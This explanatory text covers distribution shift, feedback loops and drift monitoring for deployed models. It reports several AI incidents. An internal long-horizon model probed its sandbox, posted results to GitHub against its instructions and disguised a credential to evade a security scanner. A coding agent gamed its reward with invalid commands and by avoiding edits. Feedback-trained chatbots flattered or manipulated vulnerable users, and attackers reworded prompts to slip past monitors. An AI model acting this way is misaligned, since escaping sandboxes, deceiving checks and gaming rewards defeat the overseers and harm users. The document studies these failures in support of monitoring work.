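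Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate per step in the situations the expert meets, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's total expected cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

A model that made one error in 1,000 steps when tested on the expert's recordings can make as many as 10 extra errors in a single run of 100 steps (0.001 × 100²).

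To see where the square comes from, suppose the learner never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils that step and all the later ones, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2} \approx 5$$

About 90% of runs have no mistakes, and the others go wrong for half their length on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger:

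1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. But $u$ is small only if mistakes are easy to undo. A car can usually steer back within a few steps, while an agent that deletes the only copy of a database may have ruined the rest of the task. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

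T15's calibration routine resembles DAgger because the software refits the decoder while he uses it to steer the cursor, and because the correct direction is always toward the green target, wherever the cursor ends up.

Language models have a similar problem, because in pretraining they learn to continue other people's text, but in use they continue their own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories full of errors.

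Models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains such models on their own replies. Another is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model handles each turn more independently.

The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a written counter where they had failed to keep the running total, since the counter only required adding 1. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten models and found that wrong answers in the prompt led them to make mistakes on problems they could otherwise solve. Adding artificial errors to the training data made models substantially more robust, as one would expect from the theory behind DAgger.

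### A model that keeps trying

Long runs can also go wrong without mistakes accumulating. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. While a limited group of staff were using it, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but its benchmark called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

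Persistence alone can make such events much more likely. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A model that stops after one attempt will almost never escape, but one that makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of escaping. A test that ends after a few minutes would hardly distinguish the two models.

OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

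Like DAgger, building evaluations from incidents adds situations that the model reached by itself. OpenAI found that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. But the replay covered failures the company already knew about, so it gives little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of the replayed failures the safeguards caught.

### When people respond to predictions

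*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one example $z$. A model is *stable* if it is the best one for the data it produces itself:

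$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest when that rate is higher. The actual default rate is 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains the model to predict 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20%, where they match the outcome. At 20%, retraining would change nothing, but the bank's own predictions would cause half of the defaults.

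The optimal model differs from the stable one. If $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the average squared error $(y-\theta)^2$ is $0.10 + 0.3\theta$, so the stable model's loss is 0.16. The optimal model predicts 0% and has a loss of only 0.10, because outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rare. Retraining would immediately replace this model, because 10% of borrowers default, which is more than it predicts.

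Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$s < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $s$ is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the bank example, $s$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition holds, and each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable model.

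If people react too strongly to predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose everyone avoids a bridge when an app forecasts congestion, leaving the road clear, and takes the bridge when the app forecasts a clear road, causing congestion. Retraining on yesterday's traffic then reverses the forecast every day. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden jumps are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold. A probe that blocks prompts above a certain score makes decisions this way.

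Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad. Stable and optimal models are close together if the sensitivity is low enough, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can converge under a weaker condition if some of the data don't depend on the model, but outside drift may keep moving the stable point.

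None of these theorems guarantees that retraining a chatbot will converge, because a large neural network's loss doesn't have the required curvature. But the distinction between stable and optimal still matters. Suppose half of the requests to a chatbot are for summaries, which it gets right 90% of the time, and half are for spreadsheets, which it gets right 40% of the time. Its success rate is 65%. Many users then stop asking it for spreadsheets, and these requests fall to a tenth of the total. The success rate rises to 85%, although the model hasn't changed and some of its users are worse off. If the developer chooses training data in proportion to current use, the next model will be trained on less spreadsheet data.

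### When users' reactions train the next model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The company began restoring the previous version the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

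The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

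The tests before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward in training. If users rate flattery highly, both the training and the trial will favour it.

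There is good evidence that people can prefer answers that may harm them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although such answers could worsen their judgment. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations with the chatbot Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had written.

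Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of giving such a signal more weight. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The larger weight lowered the helpfulness score more than the smaller one did, while both lowered the safety score by a similar amount. Too much training on hearts led to replies that ended with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

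A developer may not notice the harm if it affects only a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones, even when these were only 2% of users, while behaving appropriately with the rest. At that rate, a check of 100 random users would include only about two of those affected.

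### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on user reactions much more often. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a programmer's code, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

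$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method needs users' reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model, since using reactions to an older version would require the ratios described earlier for reusing replies. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and starts the next training step within 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. They benefited mostly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

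The company uses a similar process for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands, and can release a new version about every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report small improvements in a live comparison, with edits that stayed in the code up 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages down 3.13%.

Cursor also describes two ways Composer exploited the reward. At first the software discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. Retraining every few hours let Cursor correct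 these problems quickly, but each round also gave the model a new opportunity to exploit the reward.

Users' choices can also act as a reward when nobody designs one. People are more likely to publish a model's output if it works, and the next model may train on what they publish. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, proved that training only on the outputs that pass such a selection is a form of reinforcement learning. If $r$ is 1 for a selected output $y$ and 0 for any other, a basic reinforcement-learning update follows the average of

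$$r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ for prompt $x$. The rejected outputs contribute nothing, and what remains is the ordinary training update on the selected ones.

The researchers had a model with 4 billion parameters attempt 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains. A program kept the valid solutions, which were used to train the next generation. After five generations, the number of problems solved had roughly tripled in two domains and risen fivefold in the third. These gains depended on a program that could check every plan. When users choose which outputs to keep, their preferences become the reward and may conflict with the model's safety training.

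### What makes a cursor's feedback reliable

The cursor's closed loop also feeds the user's reactions back into training, and with PRI-T the user's corrections help the decoder recover from its errors. This works because the decoder is trained to move the cursor to the user's target and because the user sees an error almost at once.

| System | What the feedback measures | When the user can notice an error |
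|---|---|---|
| Cursor decoder | where the user steers next | within a fraction of a second |
| Code completion | whether the user accepts the suggestion | at once for an unwanted suggestion, perhaps months later for a hidden bug |
| Chatbot giving advice | whether the user likes the reply | perhaps only after acting on it, or never |

Chatbots also get much sparser feedback than neural decoders. A person steering a cursor gives information at every moment, including when the decoder is working badly. Han and colleagues found that chatbot users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note.

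Even when the user and the decoder share a goal, changing the decoder doesn't always help. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) models the user and the decoder as jointly optimising one objective. If the model's assumptions hold, adapting both can't do better than choosing the best fixed decoder at the start and letting the user learn it. In practice, drift makes a fixed decoder worse, so some adaptation is necessary. But *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that rapid updates can disrupt what the user has learned. Rapid updates to a chatbot could similarly disrupt what people have learned about how to phrase requests for it.

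When both sides adapt, it's also hard to tell from the data what caused a change. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examined an experiment in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while its decoder adapted to them. The experiment could show how the users and decoder behaved together but could not, in general, identify how the users were adapting. A developer who sees prompts change after a release faces a similar difficulty. Keeping some randomly chosen users on the old model after the release would help, because outside events affect both groups.

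### People who look for failures

Some users want the system to fail, for example so that it helps with a cyberattack instead of refusing. They look for inputs that the monitor misses rather than waiting for drift to produce one.

A chosen change to the activations can move a probe's score much further than a random change of the same size. Suppose the score is $w\cdot a + c$, where the activation vector $a$ has $d$ numbers, and $a$ moves a distance $r$. If the direction is random, the score typically changes by about $r\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt d$. If someone could choose the direction, the score could change by $r\lVert w\rVert$, which is 64 times as much for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Attackers choose words rather than activations, so they can't move the vector freely, but they can try many wordings and keep one that works.

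An average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of protection against a determined attacker. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also concentrate on a known weakness. The windowed Gemini probe missed far more attacks disguised as stories than attacks in long prompts, so an attacker who knew this would use the story disguise. Once someone publishes a successful prompt, a very rare input may become common within a day.

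Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a case of performative prediction. In their model, people change their features to get a better score, weighing the benefit against the effort of changing. Repeated retraining can converge if features are hard to change, because the data then respond only slightly to a new classifier. If features are easy to change, the sensitivity $s$ is high and the guarantee of convergence no longer applies. Rewording a prompt takes very little effort, so a developer who retrains a monitor on last month's attacks should expect different ones next month. Testers who search for failures can find some of these new attacks in advance, but random samples of ordinary conversations are unlikely to include them.

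Training a model against its monitor can likewise shift the model's activations away from the patterns the monitor detects. However, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that continually updating the probes kept the monitored property detectable.

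## Can harmful drift be detected without labels?

Unlabelled data can show that a model's inputs have changed. To tell whether the change is harmful, a developer also needs some true labels or an assumption about the kind of drift.

### Changed inputs and harmful changes

Suppose a company uses a classifier to find complaints in customer messages. When the company expands to a new city, the messages begin to mention unfamiliar street names. A test that compares old and new messages will raise an alarm, but people complain in the same words as before and the classifier is just as accurate. Later the company decides to count refund requests, which make up a tenth of all messages, as complaints. The messages don't change, so no test on them can detect the problem, but the classifier's error rate rises by up to 10 percentage points.

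People can't reliably judge the harm by looking at the inputs either. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and gave it distorted ones. Of the distortions they show, which include blurring and zigzag lines, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error beyond the tolerated level, though it arguably looks the mildest to a person.

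### A score that tracked a cursor

In some settings, changes in the inputs track harm closely. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* introduced a score called MINDFUL and tested it on T11 and T5 as they controlled a cursor with fixed decoders. T11 had 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 had six over 28 days. The paper measured performance by angle error, the angle between the decoded direction and the direction to the target. T11's angle error averaged 27° in the first three months and 88° after that, close to the 90° expected from random movement.

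The score works as follows:

1. Take the moments from the first session (the first two for T5) when the angle error was below 4°. These are the reference.
2. Describe each moment by nine numbers: five combinations of the electrodes' signals that capture much of their variation, the decoder's horizontal and vertical velocity, and the same two velocities 20 milliseconds earlier.
3. Compute the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of these numbers in the reference, and the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ in a later 60-second window.
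4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions with these means and covariances:

$$\frac12\left(\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_0) + (\mu_t-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_0) - 9 + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_0}\right)$$

The score is zero if the means and covariances haven't changed. If one independent feature's standard deviation doubles and nothing else changes, the score is 0.32. Only the first step uses the targets.

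The score's correlation with the median angle error in the same window was 0.93 for T11 and 0.72 for T5. Successive windows shared 59 of their 60 seconds, and much of the change occurred between sessions, so these correlations are based on far fewer independent observations than there are windows.

Several features of the experiment made harmful drift easier to detect without labels. Each person repeated one task with targets in all directions, so a change in the recordings was unlikely to come from a change in what he wanted to do. The decoder was fixed, so the software wasn't compensating for changes in tuning, but it was already correcting for changes in the average signal, which left mostly the more harmful kinds of drift. Pairs of sessions with less similar tuning did have higher scores (correlations of −0.81 and −0.78). The closed loop may also have helped, because a person whose cursor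 goes astray may push harder, pause or steer against the error, which changes the recordings further.

Without these conditions, the score is harder to interpret. An hour of vertical scrolling would change the recordings without doing any harm. When the researchers limited the reference to one direction of movement, the scores rose and generally tracked the error less well. T11's scores still tracked his errors when the reference came from web browsing, but the later sessions all used the original task. An adaptive decoder might also keep the cursor accurate while the recordings drift.

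Even a fixed decoder needs a threshold score that triggers recalibration. T11's scores reached about 2.75 and T5's only about 0.9, so each person needs his own threshold, and setting it requires some sessions where the decoder's errors are known.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach is to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of its labelled validation examples. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7. If only 82% of the new examples exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

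Among the examples above the threshold, some answers are wrong, and among those below it, some are right. The estimate is correct only if these two groups are the same size:

$$\Pr(\text{confident and wrong}) = \Pr(\text{unconfident and right})$$

The choice of threshold makes them equal on the validation data. ATC assumes that they stay equal after the shift.

This often works well. On natural shifts of the ImageNet photo collection, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the classifier's confidence. ATC did much worse when familiar categories contained new kinds of object, such as breeds of animal missing from training. Its average error was then 7 to 18 points, depending on the data set, which was still better than the 22 to 30 points for averaging confidence.

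Other methods make other assumptions:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | accuracy on old labelled data, reweighted to match the new inputs | the correct output for an input changes |
| Average confidence | the classifier's average confidence | the classifier is overconfident on new data |
| Agreement | how often two separately trained classifiers agree | both make the same mistakes |
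| ATC | share of examples above the threshold | confident mistakes become more common than unconfident right answers |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that such methods commonly make the first assumption, a fixed $P(y\mid x)$. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that under a shift, confidence can stop tracking accuracy, and agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong. All four methods can fail under concept shift, because a model gives an outdated answer about Messi's team with the same confidence as before. Duan's predictions of which probes go stale have a similar weakness, since they rely on new updates resembling earlier ones.

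Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, a counterpart to the impossibility theorems for adaptation. Suppose a click decoder outputs "click" in 60% of the moments when the user wants one and never at other times. During calibration, the user wants a click half the time, so the decoder outputs "click" 30% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time. In a later session, it outputs "click" 6% of the time.

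The unlabelled data can be the same under label shift and covariate shift. Under label shift, the user wants to click only 10% of the time, and the error rate has fallen to 4%. Under covariate shift, the user still wants to click in 29% of the recordings that produce no click, as during calibration. These recordings now make up 94% of the total, so the error rate has risen to 27%.

### Checking as often as one likes

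With true labels, a developer can measure the error directly, but repeated checks cause false alarms. If nothing has drifted, a developer who runs a fresh test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a confidence bound that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Let $R_P$ be the model's risk (its average loss) on the source, and $U$ an upper bound on it from labelled source data. As labelled target examples arrive, the software computes a lower bound $L_t$ on the target risk $R_Q$ such that

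$$\Pr(\text{at any time } t,\ L_t > R_Q) \le \delta_Q$$

An ordinary confidence bound limits the chance of error at one time chosen in advance, while this one limits it for all times together. The alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the developer is willing to tolerate. If $U$ is wrong with probability at most $\delta_P$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_P+\delta_Q$. This requires a bounded loss and independent examples, but no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also covers concept shift.

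When the distribution keeps changing, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, which can make it very slow to raise an alarm. Suppose the error rate is 5% for a year and then jumps to 15%, and the tolerated increase is 5 points. The average doesn't pass 10% until a year after the jump. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and respond to the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then applies to the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1,000 steps if each test has a 0.1% chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay for such methods grows as the increase in risk shrinks.

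In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a second model in place of labels from deployment. They trained it on labelled source data to predict when the first model makes large errors, and their method raises an alarm when too many new examples have a high predicted error. Even inaccurate error predictors were useful when the shift added groups of inputs that the first model handled badly. To limit false alarms, the method assumes that harmless examples with a high predicted error don't become more common. But this assumption doesn't ensure that the method detects harm. If the refund requests in the earlier example had low predicted errors before the company changed its definition, they would still have low predicted errors afterwards.

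### A few human labels and many from a model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources. A second model labels many new examples, and people label a few. The estimated risk is

$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{model, many}} + \big(\bar\ell_{\text{human, few}} - \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{model, few}}\big)$$

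Each $\bar\ell$ is the monitored model's average loss computed from one set of labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the second model affects the estimate. The term in brackets corrects the second model's bias.

Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the second model's labels imply an 8% error rate on 1,500 answers. On another 100 answers, its labels imply 7%, while human labels give 10%. The estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%), or 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the term in parentheses corrects for that model's bias. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the lower bound rises sooner after a harmful shift.

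The researchers tested this on a 2-billion-parameter language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions per step. From step 200, they added questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. The average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, while human labels alone took until about step 530, so the combined method needed about 30 fewer human labels. The alarm time also depended on the quality of the second model, averaging step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

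These delays are long for a severe shift, especially since the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. But in a similar test on images, a method that used no new labels never raised an alarm during the experiment.

### Has the system's behaviour changed?

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to follow a different distribution. Each interaction gets a score, such as whether the model refused or whether the user corrected it. Software combines the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$ and raises an alarm at the first time when

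$$W_t > b$$

A higher threshold $b$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. Xie points out that interactions within a conversation depend on each other, and that users' later requests depend on the model's earlier answers, so the guarantees of methods that assume independent examples may not hold.

Someone also has to choose the score before knowing what will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the software revise it as data arrive. Before each new text $X_t$, the software uses the earlier ones to choose a function $f_t$ that should score higher if a change has happened. It then updates a total that starts at zero:

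$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t), \qquad r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(Z_i)$$

The $Z_i$ are $m$ texts from before the change, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Without a change, $r_t$ averages about zero and $M_t$ grows by about 1 per step on average. After a change that $f_t$ detects, $M_t$ grows exponentially. If the alarm goes off when $M_t$ reaches 1,000, a false alarm takes at least about 1,000 texts on average, provided that $m$ is large enough. In the experiments, 30 texts were enough.

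One version uses yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model as the score. When more restaurant reviews began to mention ambiance, the monitor learned to use questions about ambiance. Another test used software that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update faster than fixed ones. Afterwards, clinicians made fewer edits to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content, and many rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved. The alarm correctly signalled a change, but the change was an improvement. The clinicians' edits helped to show this because they serve as partial labels.

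Other tests were less successful. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detectors on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One detector caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A label-free detector flagged 11 and 16 of them, but also 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. In ordinary dialogues the decline began with the first turn, so the detectors had no healthy period to use as a reference. MINDFUL had one because the researchers knew when the cursor was working well.

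Customers who use a model through an API can also test whether the provider has changed it, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes, but this doesn't show whether the change did harm. Some answers also differ when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT versions in which the same version's answers differed from its earlier ones 2.8% to 7.0% of the time.

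### The price of a label

How many labels does it take to detect a rise in the error rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$? For a single one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

| Rise in the error rate | Labels needed | Errors expected at the old and new rates |
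|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | about 820 | 41 and 57 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | about 8,000 | 8 and 16 |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | about 800,000 | 8 and 16 |

If each label takes a minute, one person would need about 14 hours to label the first row and nearly seven years of full-time work to label the last. The formula assumes that the developer already knows the old rate exactly. For rare failures, detecting a doubling takes about $8/p_0$ labels, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many.

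A large chatbot may have 800,000 conversations in a day, far more than people can label. If an automated grader flags one conversation in 1,000, people have only 800 to check. But they never see the failures that the grader misses, which may include new kinds of failure. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has only a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

Combining human and model labels doesn't remove this problem. A sample of 1,000 human labels will usually include no real failures, so the correction term can correct for the second model's false alarms but provides almost no information about the failures that model misses. The monitor keeps its guarantee against false alarms but has little chance of detecting the rise.

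When failures are rare and severe, a single confirmed case is enough reason to investigate. Waiting for a statistically significant increase makes little sense, because about 16 failures will have happened by the time the test in the last row can detect a doubling.

Developers can also search for such failures instead of waiting for them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note that direct sampling, including the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, becomes imprecise when failures are rare enough. Their method reaches rare events in stages. If the software keeps the most extreme tenth of the replies, generates prompts similar to those that produced them, and repeats this twice more, it reaches behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce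 extremely long replies. The method requires a severity score that rises gradually, which reply length provides but a sudden dangerous action may not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses weighted sampling, as Wu and Hilton did, but draws replies to a given prompt from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

Both methods can compare a model before and after an update. But like Wu and Hilton's estimates, the results apply only to the prompts the tester chose, so they can't show a change in what users send.
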